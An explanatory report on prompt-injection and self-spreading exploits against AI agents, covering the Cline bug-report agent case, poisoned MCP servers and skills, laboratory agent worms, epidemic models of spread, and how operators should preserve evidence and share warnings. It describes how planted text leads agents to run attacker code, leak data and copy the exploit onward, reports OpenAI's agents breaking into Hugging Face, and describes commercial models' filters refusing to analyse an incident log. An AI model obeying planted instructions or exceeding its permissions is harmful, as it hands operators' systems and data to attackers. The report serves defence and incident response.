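# Sharing Incident Reports Across Operators When an AI Agent Exploit Spreads

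## Spreading agent exploits and the emergency response team model

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, memory and messages. An agent exploit is an input, tool or technique that makes an agent act against the interests or rules of the organisation running it. Some exploits spread to other agents, either through agents they have already compromised or through a source that many agents share. Since 1988, computer security has had the computer emergency response team (CERT) to deal with spreading attacks. A CERT receives reports of security problems, coordinates the response and warns others at risk. A case from early 2026 illustrates what a similar body for agents would have to handle.

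### The Cline case

Cline is an open-source coding agent that programmers install in their editors, with about five million installs by the company's count. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added another agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to their GitHub page to read each new bug report and draft a first response. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent had permission to run commands. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher adnanthekhan, describes how text in a bug report's title could make the agent run an attacker's code, and how the attacker could then steal the credentials Cline uses to publish its software.

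The technique is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. It works because a language model takes in its owner's instructions and outside material as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) concludes that nobody can fully eliminate such attacks by design, and OpenAI calls prompt injection an open challenge. Researchers, including Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), call it indirect prompt injection when the instructions arrive in outside material such as emails, documents or code repositories.

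The researcher reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026, followed up on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, and received only a ticket number. He made the problem public on 9 February. Cline removed the agent the same day and replaced its credentials, but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February an unknown person used the credential that still worked to release a tampered version of Cline's command-line tool, which installed a second agent, OpenClaw, on every machine that downloaded it. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an account by the security vendor grith.ai, which put the number of downloads at about 4,000 in the eight hours before Cline withdrew the release. According to the AI Incident Database, Cline said that OpenClaw was not malicious and that it had found no evidence of exposed user data.

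The link between the researcher's test material and the thief's attack is less certain than the rest of this chain. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a separate investigation, states that the thief found the material before the researcher published it and then used the prompt injection. The researcher only presumes this happened. The 4,000 machines received a tampered package, not the original injected text.

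For the bug-report agent, Anthropic was the developer, the company that makes the model or the agent software. Cline was the operator, the organisation that runs an agent, whether or not it also built the agent. Cline was also the developer of its own coding agent, and the programmers who installed that agent were its operators. The programmers had no part in the bug-report agent and probably did not know it existed.

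### Three routes of spread

Agents can spread an exploit through the messages they send each other. Inside a company, one agent may read documents, a second query a database and a third write up the result. If the first takes in a malicious instruction and passes it on as an ordinary task, the second may carry it out without checking where it came from. Infobae's *El nuevo peligro de la IA* (2026) reports that Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, found weaknesses of this kind at JPMorgan Chase, Rapid7, Weaviate and French government bodies, among others. His attacks were proofs of concept and, according to *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, relied on a default setting under which an agent trusts any other agent on the internal network. A flaw in a Google tool that connects agents to databases scored 8 out of 10 for severity, while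 one at Rapid7 scored 2.7.

Mohiuddin's attacks moved between agents inside one organisation, but email could carry an injection to other organisations. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that, in testing, OpenAI's red-teaming system GPT-Red found injections that led agents to copy the injected text into their own emails and files, much like a computer worm. OpenAI observed no effect outside simulated tools. Neither Mohiuddin nor OpenAI documented an injection spreading unaided from one company's agents to another's.

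There is much better evidence for spread through a shared source, meaning a tool, add-on or package that many operators use. Many agents reach their tools through programs called MCP servers, which use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard Anthropic launched in 2024. Microsoft publishes an MCP server for Azure DevOps, its service for managing software projects. Manifold Security found that this server gave agents the text of proposed code changes, including hidden comments, without the markings Microsoft had added elsewhere to help models tell data from instructions. In Manifold's test, an agent reviewing a change read a confidential page from another project and posted it where the attacker could see it. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review Agents* (2026) notes that the test worked with two agents from different developers,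 Copilot CLI and Claude Code. The attack also required a reviewer with wider access than the attacker and an agent allowed to use tools without asking, so not every operator using the server was exposed.

Skills, packaged instructions that extend what an agent can do, spread through marketplaces. SecurityWeek reports that the security firm Straiker examined 3,505 skills on one marketplace, ClawHub, and judged 71 overtly malicious and another 73 high-risk. One instructed agents to store the keys to their owners' cryptocurrency wallets unprotected and to buy a worthless token. *Built on ClawHub, Spread on Moltbook* (Somalkar and Regalado, 2026) describes how the skill's publisher also ran an account that posed as an agent on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and recommended the skill to agents there. The token's market value was about $2,400, which suggests that little money had gone into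 it. But malicious skills can spread widely. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who cloned skills and added code to steal credentials later. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million downloads, though this figure does not measure the number of victims.

Ordinary software packages carry exploits between operators too. On 8 October 2026, researchers found a malicious release of a package that programmers use to run agents on the Tensorlake platform. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) links the release to a worm that steals publishing credentials and tries to release tampered versions of the victim's other packages. The worm ran when a programmer installed the package and needed no prompt injection.

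An attacker can also plant content where many agents will read it. The clearest example is Moltbook, where one bot's output becomes another bot's input, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out. According to Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw*, an OpenClaw agent keeps a checklist that typically sends it to fetch new posts every 30 minutes to four hours, with no human choosing what it reads. *When Agents Talk* (2026) classified 18.28% of the posts it analysed as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Some of those posts are merely abusive, so the share that would work as an exploit must be lower. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google and the security firm Forcepoint have both found planted instructions on live web pages, some of them harmless pranks and others meant to steal data, delete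 files or commit payment fraud.

How an exploit spreads affects who can be warned. A registry can pull a bad package and may know who downloaded it, and a company can trace which of its own agents exchanged messages. Warning operators is harder when the exploit is on a web page, because nobody keeps a list of the agents that have read it.

### The Morris worm and the first CERT

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. It got in through flaws in common Unix software, weak passwords and trust relationships between networked machines. It often infected the same machine repeatedly until the machine became unusable. The usual estimate is that it infected about 6,000 of some 60,000 connected computers, though both numbers were rough guesses.

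Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analyzed the worm and wrote fixes within days, but getting the fixes to everyone else was harder. Many sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves, which also cut off the email that would have brought help, and administrators had no agreed place to call. Before the end of the month, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up the first CERT at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

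A single victim in 1988 could see little beyond its own machines, so it could not tell whether other sites had the same problem. It also had no particular standing with software vendors and could not easily convince strangers that its fix was genuine. The CERT had a contact address that people knew in advance. It could compare reports from several sites, keep the sites' names confidential, press vendors for a fix, and publish warnings that readers had reason to believe.

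A CERT's work begins with intake, which requires someone to read incoming reports. Apparently nobody at Cline did so for the first five weeks of 2026. Staff then verify the report by reproducing the problem and judging how serious it is. Next they coordinate the response by working out whose products share the flaw, telling those suppliers, and agreeing on a repair and a date. They then warn everyone exposed, with enough detail to act on. Finally, they follow up to check that the repair worked. The Cline case shows the need for this last step most clearly. On 10 February the researcher passed on an anonymous claim that the stolen credentials still worked, and Cline replied that it had replaced them all, but somebody used one a week later.

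Other bodies do related work. A supplier's own response team, such as the Microsoft Security Response Center, handles flaws in that supplier's products and answers to the supplier, whereas a CERT serves a country, a network or the public and has to deal with many suppliers at once. Companies in one sector, such as banking, can exchange threat information as members of an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). ISACs grew out of a 1998 US presidential directive, and the US government proposed one for AI in 2025. FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, is an international association of response teams. It was formed in 1990, after the new teams had trouble working with each other during another worm outbreak. It gives its members trusted contacts and common standards, including the severity scale behind scores like Google's 8 out of 10. An operator with a compromised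 agent would not normally call FIRST, but the operator's CERT might do so to find its counterpart abroad.

### Where the model fits agents badly

A CERT verifies a report by reproducing it. A conventional software flaw usually reproduces every time under the same conditions, but an agent exploit may work only some of the time. The firm Pandex planted harmless test packages under names that companies' published guidance for agents pointed to by mistake, then asked agents to build something from that guidance. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports that two OpenAI models ran the planted code at least 90% of the time, and that Claude Opus 4.8, on a medium setting, ran it 30% of the time. At a rate of 30%, if each try is independent, a verifier who stopped after five tries would miss a real exploit about one time in six.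 The agent's surroundings matter too. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents assemble tools and data sources as they run, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing.

Some agent exploits may also leave developers with nothing to patch. The firm Forever Security found a planted instruction file in a customer's downloads folder and got the same attack to work on OpenAI's Codex and on Claude Code. Both agents are built to follow files of that type, so the developers had no bug to fix, according to the firm's account in TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. Other exploits can be at least partly fixed. Google closed the hole in its database tool, and Cline ended its exposure to new injections by removing one agent. Elad Meged of Novee Security, who found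 flaws in agents from three developers, told Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) that prompt injection was only the delivery mechanism in each, and that the vulnerabilities lay in the software around the model, which determines what is trusted. Developers can repair that software, but the model remains prone to following planted text, and Meged learned from each of Anthropic's repairs where to try next. A warning about an agent exploit will therefore often have to recommend a change of settings or permissions, where a traditional advisory could link to an update.

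One exploit can also affect many products because they rest on the same model. Researchers at the AI Now Institute built an attack that worked without modification on three Claude models and on GPT-5.5, as ITPro reports in *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against you*. In a commentary for SC Media, the co-founders of AIUC, a company that sells insurance and standards for agents, argue that an incident at one company can affect many others because their models and connected systems are similar. They have a commercial interest in this claim, but the tests on several developers' agents support it. How far it holds is unsettled. Pustozerova and colleagues list how to determine whether an agent vulnerability generalises as an open research question, and Pandex's range of 30% to over 90% shows how much a change of model can matter. A CERT therefore could not assume that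 every product on an affected model was at risk, or that any was safe.

Finally, developers do not know all their operators. A developer that sells access to a model knows its account holders but not the businesses that use the products those account holders build. One that publishes a model for free download may not know any of its operators. Conventional software, especially open-source software, has the same problem, which CERTs addressed by publishing their warnings for anyone to read. For agents, even the suppliers can be hard to find. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, the vendor OX Security studied more than half a million software components and could identify an owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of packages on npm, a large software registry.

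### One report, many exposed operators

Real attacks of this sort are still uncommon. Pustozerova and colleagues count relatively few documented incidents in operation and note that attackers mostly prefer cheaper methods such as phishing and stolen passwords. When someone finds an agent exploit, the report usually goes only to the company whose product it was found in, as Meged's findings did. Anthropic paid him a bounty in every round, and he thinks it was right to, but a bounty puts a price on one bug in one product and lets the company treat each finding as isolated. He attacked the developers' default configurations, so any organisation running them unchanged was equally exposed. Cline's bug-report agent used one of Anthropic's standard components with unsafe settings, a mistake the security firm Aikido had publicly described. The researcher who noticed it at Cline reported it to Cline,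 but nobody was responsible for finding out who else had made it.

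## How soon a warning must arrive to matter

Nearly seven weeks passed between the researcher's first report to Cline and the release of the tampered package, so a warning to other operators with the same set-up could have taken a month and still arrived in time. An exploit that copies itself from agent to agent may allow far less time, depending mostly on its doubling time, which is how long the number of compromised agents takes to double. Measurements of doubling times between real companies are scarce, so any estimate has to draw on laboratory tests, a handful of field cases and data on older internet worms.

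### Laboratory tests

In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi showed that this kind of spread was possible by building an AI worm for email assistants that store incoming mail and look it up when they draft replies. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts the test, which used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the failed energy company whose emails are public. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. Because the worm spread through these messages, it could move only as fast as the mail did.

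*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to one million agents chatting in random pairs. One agent started with a doctored image in its memory, and any agent holding the image could pass it on when its turn came to ask a question. Nearly all the agents had it after 27 to 31 rounds. The number of carriers multiplies with each round, so by the paper's calculation a billion agents would need only about 14 more rounds than a million.

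*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents, each with one agent compromised at the start. The exploit had spread to all ten agents in the smallest town by turn 4.7 and to all 20 in the next smallest by turn 6.3. It grew almost exponentially, then slowed as fewer uncompromised agents remained. But it depended on a trick that made each agent's memory system rate the planted text as highly important, and it died out after about three turns without it.

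Rounds and turns have no fixed length in hours, so these results don't show how long a CERT would have. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) came closer by testing software that people actually run. The test linked several unmodified copies of the open-source agent OpenClaw on one machine through a simulated chat channel. The exploit writes itself into an agent's startup instructions, runs the attacker's commands and then sends itself to other agents. It completed all three steps in 63% of 2,250 trials with five models. In one logged run, a compromised agent greeted a newcomer, and 115 seconds later the newcomer was sending the exploit to a third agent.

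Zhang and colleagues also projected the exploit's spread through 40,000 agents, each in contact with five others per cycle. With the most compliant model, the exploit neared its maximum spread in seven or eight cycles, though elsewhere the paper gives about five. OpenClaw agents usually check Moltbook every 30 minutes to four hours. If a cycle lasted that long, eight cycles would take four to 32 hours, but this estimate depends on both the projection and the assumed cycle length. The researchers expect slower spread outside the laboratory, where people may notice odd requests and busy channels dilute the planted message.

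Exploits that travel in files seem to spread more slowly. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports on simulated workplaces and households in which personal assistants never contact each other and only read files that their users exchange. In the larger runs, which had 30 agents, the exploit reached 60% to 100% of them, depending on the model. But it compromised only about one new agent every two time steps, because clean assistants seldom opened contaminated files. About 53% of compromised agents passed it to nobody, and the most prolific fifth caused 69% of the transmissions. Agents compromised early passed it to 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. An average above one is enough to keep the exploit growing, but 30 agents are too few to show how it would grow among 100,000.

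The exploit also has to survive being passed between agents. It spread an average of 3.0 hops out of a possible five when Zhang's agents retyped the text for each other, and 4.8 when it travelled in a skill, which no agent rewords. However, rewording does not always weaken an exploit. *Самораспространяющиеся инструкции могут передаваться между ИИ-агентами* (2026), in the Russian security magazine Xakep, describes a test in which researchers from Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL passed four exploits down chains of 20 agents. All four survived, and some changed along the way into versions that compromised new agents more reliably than the originals.

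### Cases in the field

In real cases, exploits have exposed many operators quickly, but mostly without copying themselves. The tampered Cline release reached about 4,000 machines in eight hours, or 500 an hour if downloads came evenly, and no machine is known to have passed it to another. In a case like this, halving the delay before a warning roughly halves the number of victims. If an exploit copies itself, delaying the warning by one doubling time doubles the number. The Tensorlake worm was built to copy itself, though through programmers' stolen credentials rather than through agents.

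The evidence on planted instructions is thinner. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 Moltbook posts containing injections within 72 hours, which shows how fast people plant them but not how many agents followed them. The planted file that Forever Security found in a customer's downloads folder contained instructions for the agent to install a malicious package. According to TechRadar, that package had gone unnoticed for about two years. The firm stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage, and the account mentions no spread to other machines.

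Håkon Måløy, a security researcher, has demonstrated but not released a worm in Microsoft's Copilot for Word. Copilot reads hidden text in a source document and copies it into the new document it is writing, which then becomes a carrier. Joos (2026) reports in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* that Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March 2026, that two attempted fixes failed, and that Måløy published after 144 days with no fix in place. This exploit spreads only when somebody reuses a document, so it would probably take days or weeks to get far, which is still less than the 144 days that passed without a fix.

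### A model of spread

Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), in *Internet Quarantine*, borrowed a standard formula from epidemiology to describe computer worms. It can be written as:

i(t) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − i0) / i0) × e^(−βt))

Here i(t) is the share of vulnerable agents that are compromised after t hours, i0 is the share at the start, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The contact rate β is the number of agents that one compromised agent compromises per hour while nearly all the others are not yet compromised. Early on, the number of compromised agents doubles every 0.693/β hours. Growth slows later because compromised agents increasingly contact others that are already compromised.

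Suppose 100,000 agents share a flaw and an attacker has compromised ten of them. Then i0 is 0.0001, and (1 − i0)/i0 is 9,999. If the doubling time is six hours, 96 hours is 16 doubling times, so e^(−βt) is 1/65,536. The formula then gives the share of agents compromised after 96 hours as 1/(1 + 0.153), or about 87%. If the doubling time is 24 hours, 96 hours is four doubling times, and the share is 1/(1 + 625), or about 0.16%, which is 160 agents. Both doubling times are assumed for illustration.

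The same formula gives the time before the exploit reaches a given share of the 100,000:

| Doubling time | 1% compromised | 10% compromised | 50% compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 6.7 days | 10.1 days | 13.3 days |
| 6 hours | 40 hours | 61 hours | 80 hours |
| 1 hour | 6.7 hours | 10.1 hours | 13.3 hours |
| 15 minutes | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 1 minute | 7 minutes | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |

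These times are measured from the moment ten agents are compromised, and the first report will usually come later. If nobody notices until 100 agents are compromised, the number will have already doubled more than three times.

The formula holds only if every agent is equally likely to meet every other, all of them are equally vulnerable, the contact rate stays constant and nobody cleans up compromised agents. Real agents will break all of these conditions, so the formula may overestimate or underestimate how fast an exploit spreads. Many compromised agents never pass the exploit on, which slows the spread. But *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) points out that on a forum where every agent reads every post, a single compromised agent can reach all the others directly, and that reliance on one model removes the variation that would otherwise slow the spread. *Collective Loss of Control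 in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise predicts that failures will cluster where agents share prompts or model versions.

Chance also affects how fast a worm spreads, especially at the start. Moore and colleagues simulated the same worm 100 times and found that after four hours it had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but about 80% at the 95th percentile. They based the rest of their study on the 95th percentile, reasoning that a defence designed for the average outbreak would fail regularly.

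### What a warning changes

In this model, a warning makes agents immune, so contacts with them cannot spread the exploit. If a warning has protected 80% of agents at the outset, only one contact in five can succeed, and the doubling time rises from six hours to 30. An outbreak that again starts with ten compromised agents reaches about 90 after 96 hours, compared with nearly 87,000 without the warning.

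Few warnings will arrive just as an exploit starts to spread. Suppose a warning reaches 80% of the agents that are still clean and makes them immune at once, but does nothing for those already compromised. At this speed of spread, each extra day of delay adds more compromised agents than the day before. About 820 agents are compromised by hour 96 if the warning arrives after 24 hours, about 6,650 if it arrives after 48 hours, and about 37,700 if it arrives after 72 hours.

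Immunity in 80% of agents slows the exploit without stopping it, because the model has no clean-up. If operators also clean their agents, partial coverage may be enough to stop it. In standard epidemic theory, an outbreak shrinks when each case causes fewer than one new case on average. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports early averages of 1.3 to 2.1 new cases per case. If those averages held outside the simulation, making roughly a quarter to a half of agents immune would be enough to shrink the outbreak. Protecting the agents whose files are most widely read would presumably reduce the spread more than protecting the same number at random.

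Clean-up alone is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues projected that if operators cleaned half of all compromised agents in every cycle, the exploit would still settle at between 37% and 58% of the population, because a cleaned agent could catch it again. In the file-sharing simulation, one contaminated file went on compromising new readers for 41 time steps, and one chain of transmission stopped for more than 20 steps before resuming. A warning that arrives after the peak can still prevent much of this later spread if operators respond by blocking the source as well as resetting their agents.

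Tests disagree on how well a warning protects an agent. According to Xakep, adding one paragraph to the agents' standing instructions to warn them about self-spreading text almost completely stopped the exploits in the Anthropic and EPFL test. The researchers tried more than 150 variants against one Claude model with this protection, and none got past the first agent in the chain. Zhang and colleagues found written instructions much less effective. The strictest set they could find in public use, which told agents not to change their own configuration at an outsider's request, cut the exploit's success rate from 65% to 37%. The two tests used different exploits and mostly different models, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

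If written instructions cut successful contacts only as much as in Zhang's tests, a warning that reached 80% of agents would lengthen a six-hour doubling time to about nine hours, rather than the 30 hours expected if it fully protected those agents. Isolating the agents' tools from the rest of the machine brought the success rate to zero in the same tests, but none of the 50 public backup and deployment files that Zhang and colleagues examined had that setting switched on. A warning just to be careful may therefore slow the spread very little, even if everybody reads it.

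### The record of internet worms

Code Red attacked servers running Microsoft's IIS web software on 19 July 2001. It infected almost 360,000 of them in 14 hours, at a peak rate of 2,000 a minute. Most owners took 16 days to fix the flaw, and thousands had not done so six weeks later. Slammer, which appeared in January 2003, spread much faster. It is usually reported to have doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute and infected most vulnerable machines within about ten minutes. Microsoft had published a fix for each flaw, about a month before Code Red and six months before Slammer, so both warnings came in time, but too few people acted on them.

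Moore and colleagues simulated Code Red to find out how quickly a defence would have had to react. They defined reaction time as the time needed to detect the worm, tell all the participants and switch on a block. Each infected machine in the simulation tried ten addresses a second, so the number of infected machines doubled about every 14 minutes.

The time available depended on what the defenders shared. If they shared the addresses of infected machines, they had to react in under 20 minutes to hold infections to 1% of vulnerable machines over 24 hours. If they shared a signature, a pattern that identifies the worm's traffic, they had about two hours. A signature allowed more time because it blocks every copy of the worm, whereas defenders who block by address have to add each newly infected machine to a list. Security teams now call both addresses and signatures indicators, meaning machine-readable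 signs of an attack. For an agent exploit, an indicator might be the name of a malicious package, a server address or a piece of text.

Faster worms left defenders much less time. If a worm probed ten times as fast as Code Red, defenders had 18 minutes to hold infections to 10% by sharing signatures, or three minutes by sharing addresses. At a hundred times Code Red's rate, even signatures had to be in place within two minutes.

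All of this assumed that everyone took part. When Moore and colleagues simulated 75% of customer networks filtering the worm after two hours, it still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filtering by the 40 largest network operators, which carry other networks' traffic, kept it below 5%. But against the worm ten times as fast as Code Red, even the 100 largest could not keep infections below 18%, however quickly they reacted, because the worm spread through the 0.3% of paths between networks that they did not cover.

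Coverage of 80% made a large difference in the earlier calculation because the exploit there spread much more slowly than Code Red. An exploit with a six-hour doubling time doubles 16 times in four days, and slowing it fivefold leaves about three doublings. Code Red, with a doubling time of 14 minutes, could double about 100 times in a single day, so slowing it fivefold would still leave about 20 doublings, more than enough to infect everything it can reach.

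AI agents have no close equivalent to the large network operators, but skill marketplaces and package registries could play a similar role by withdrawing a bad item for everyone at once. A developer that hosts a model could screen the text going into it. Stopping injections on ordinary web pages would require many more organisations to act.

### Which exploits a warning can stop

Moore and colleagues considered 24 hours a fair minimum for highly motivated specialists to produce and distribute a treatment. That estimate is probably optimistic for agents, because an exploit that works only some of the time is hard to reproduce. For the 100,000 agents in the example, a 24-hour response limits the damage to 1% only if the doubling time is at least 3.6 hours. If people need three days to verify a report, send the warning and act on it, the doubling time must be at least about 11 hours.

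People sharing reports by ordinary means can therefore deal with exploits that depend on human habits, such as reusing a Word document or passing files between colleagues. They can also deal with almost any flaw that somebody finds before an attacker uses it, however fast an exploit could spread. Examples are the Cline flaw and the flaws that Code Red and Slammer later exploited. People can limit the damage from poisoned packages and skills too, but an automatic block is better if 500 machines an hour are downloading the package.

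Defenders need automatic indicators once the doubling time falls below a few hours. Exploits that agents pass to each other in busy channels and packages that publish copies of themselves probably spread this fast. If defenders could distribute and apply an indicator within an hour of the first ten compromises, they could hold the damage to 1% as long as the doubling time was at least about nine minutes. Meeting that deadline would be hard, because somebody or something would also have to recognise the exploit within the same hour.

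Blocking an exploit also requires that some part of it stay the same. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the main version of the attack relied on the attacker's server, and 96% to 100% of compromised assistants sent files there, so blocking one address would have broken that version. Text that agents reword at every hop is harder to match. Moore and colleagues noted that if a worm changed with every copy, signatures would work no better than lists of infected addresses. For Code Red, that would have cut the time available from two hours to 20 minutes.

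A worm built at the University of Toronto shows how far this could go, though it attacks computers, not agents. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes how it uses a language model to work out a new attack for each machine, so an indicator from one victim may not match the attack on the next. TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* reports that it took control of 73.8% of an isolated test network in seven days. That is slow enough for people to respond, but the worm also used recently published security advisories to exploit three flaws, so a public warning can help such an attack as well as the defenders.

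An exploit that doubles every minute or two would spread too fast for people or automatic indicators to stop. The two-minute hand-off in Zhang's test suggests that an exploit could approach this speed among agents in a shared channel, and it might spread even faster through a forum that many agents read continuously. Nobody has shown this happening between real companies, and the slower file-sharing results are a reason not to assume it will. If it did, only agents already configured to resist the exploit would be safe. A warning could help only if someone reported the exploit when it was still a laboratory finding or a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

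## Writing the report and entering it in a shared registry

A useful report of an agent exploit lets people who have never seen the affected system reproduce the problem and check whether their own systems have it. Much of the evidence they need exists only briefly, so the operator who notices something wrong has to save it before resetting the agent or deleting the bad file.

### Evidence to preserve

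The first thing to save is the agent's trajectory, the sequence of steps that led to the incident. The last step may be an email the agent should not have sent, and the cause may be a document it read an hour earlier. Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on 23 experts from universities and industry, list 17 elements that a security report on an agent should cover. For the trajectory, they want every message between the agent and its user and all the model's reasoning text. That text can show where a planted instruction took effect, although it does not always match the process that produced the action.

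The report then lists each tool call, with the exact tool, the arguments the agent supplied and the response it got. It also separates the tools the agent could have used from those it did use, because a compromised agent misusing a harmless tool requires a different fix from a malicious tool. Raw logs are often too low-level for this. For example, a logged click at some point on a web page is of little use unless someone can establish that it landed on an "approve" button.

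Operators need a separate record of everything the agent read from and wrote to its memory, because an instruction saved there can outlive the file it came from, and an attacker can plant one in small pieces over months. EU law requires operators of some AI systems to keep logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short to catch such a compromise.

The report should then describe the agent's permissions and the chain of delegation. Investigators need to know whether the agent was acting under an employee's account or its own identity, and whether a person approved the harmful step. If one agent passed the task to another, tracing the task back to the original request helps show whether the fault lay in the first agent, the second or the message between them. When an exploit is spreading, investigators can also use the messages between agents to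 identify which agents to check next.

Version numbers are easy to overlook, but they matter because the same model may run inside a dozen products, each with its own filters and instructions, and a supplier can change a hosted model without its users noticing. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls for the exact model and system version, the version of each tool, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is.

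Finally, the operator should keep a full copy of the web page, email or tool description that the agent read, not just a link, because the attacker can change or remove the original. A compromised agent may also alter its own logs, so the operator should store the copies where the agent cannot write.

Ezell and colleagues propose that reports contain redacted logs, versions and basic facts about the tools, while the company keeps the complete logs and records of recent changes for investigators who ask. Their framework is mainly about finding causes, and Pustozerova and colleagues consider it aimed at incidents without an attacker. Pustozerova and colleagues add records of memory, delegation and communication between agents, which are the most likely to reveal how an exploit spreads. The framework from Ezell and colleagues is more practical about what to hand over. It also shows why operators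 should not rely on the developer's copy. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the developer stored nothing.

### When a model refuses to read the evidence

An agent can take thousands of actions in a weekend, more than a person can read in time to warn anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face then had a log of more than 17,000 events to analyze, which it first sent to leading commercial models. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

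Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. The company says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days and produced a timeline, a list of affected credentials and a set of indicators. The attacker's data, including the credentials mentioned in it, stayed within the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need one. A small operator may lack the hardware to run one, and would then need an outside investigator or a CERT that has it.

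### Testing whether an exploit transfers

Once the operator can reproduce the exploit, the next task is to find out who else is exposed. A tester can run it repeatedly against the original agent to get a success rate, then try it on the same product with a different model, and then on a different product with the original model. If the exploit still works with a different model but fails on a different product, the fault is probably in the software around the model. Before each run, the tester should reset the agent's memory and give it the same permissions. The tester should also replace the harmful action with a harmless one that they can detect.

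If an exploit also works on a second product, that is strong evidence that the second product's operators need a warning. It is unclear how often this happens. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) claim in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that an attack on one system will likely succeed on another, but they give no figures.

A failure is much weaker evidence than a success, because an exploit that works only some of the time can fail several tries in a row, and a verifier who stops early can miss it. If tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, 20 failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 14%. Ruling out a rate of 5% takes 59 failures, and ruling out 1% takes 299. Low rates matter when many agents are exposed, because an exploit that works 1% of the time on a page that 100,000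 agents read would compromise about 1,000 of them.

A negative result can be misleading even after many runs. The tester's copy may have fewer tools or stricter permissions than the copies other companies run, and an attacker can reword a planted instruction that failed. The supplier may also have fixed a hosted product between the incident and the test without announcing it. A report should therefore include the number of runs, the date and the version. It should avoid the phrase "not affected" unless there is a structural reason for it, such as a product never loading tool descriptions and therefore not being vulnerable to a poisoned one.

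### One form for many recipients

A researcher whose exploit works on several products has to report it to several companies, usually on different forms. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 reporting systems, four run for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and the rest run by security bodies and databases. The longest form, from the research organisation MITRE, had 53 fields, and the shortest, one of OpenAI's, had seven. The forms required between four and about 20 fields to be filled in. Three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, eight had some process for coordinating with other organisations, and nine offered a route to publication.

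Most forms asked for the model's name but not its version or how the reporter had accessed it, details that developers said they needed to find the problem. Only CERT's and Google's forms asked whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to, although recipients considered this critical to deciding what to handle first. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might share the flaw. Zhu and colleagues estimated that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

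FLARE-AI is their attempt to replace those forms with one. The open-source website was designed with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations and released as a demo on 1 July 2026. It is meant to send reports to the existing systems, and it accepts reports of any flaw or incident in any general-purpose AI system. Reporters must fill in six fields and may fill in up to 30.

The form has eight steps. In the first, the reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether the case involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last question is yes, the form stops the submission and refers the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine whether the report is classed as a real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability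 or hazard. In the second step, the reporter identifies the affected system and can give contact details.

In the next steps, the reporter enters the impact, a description, evidence, instructions for reproducing the problem and any plans to publish. The site skips questions that don't apply to that type of report. In the eighth step, the site suggests recipients, and the reporter downloads the report and chooses who should get it. The site doesn't keep a copy by default.

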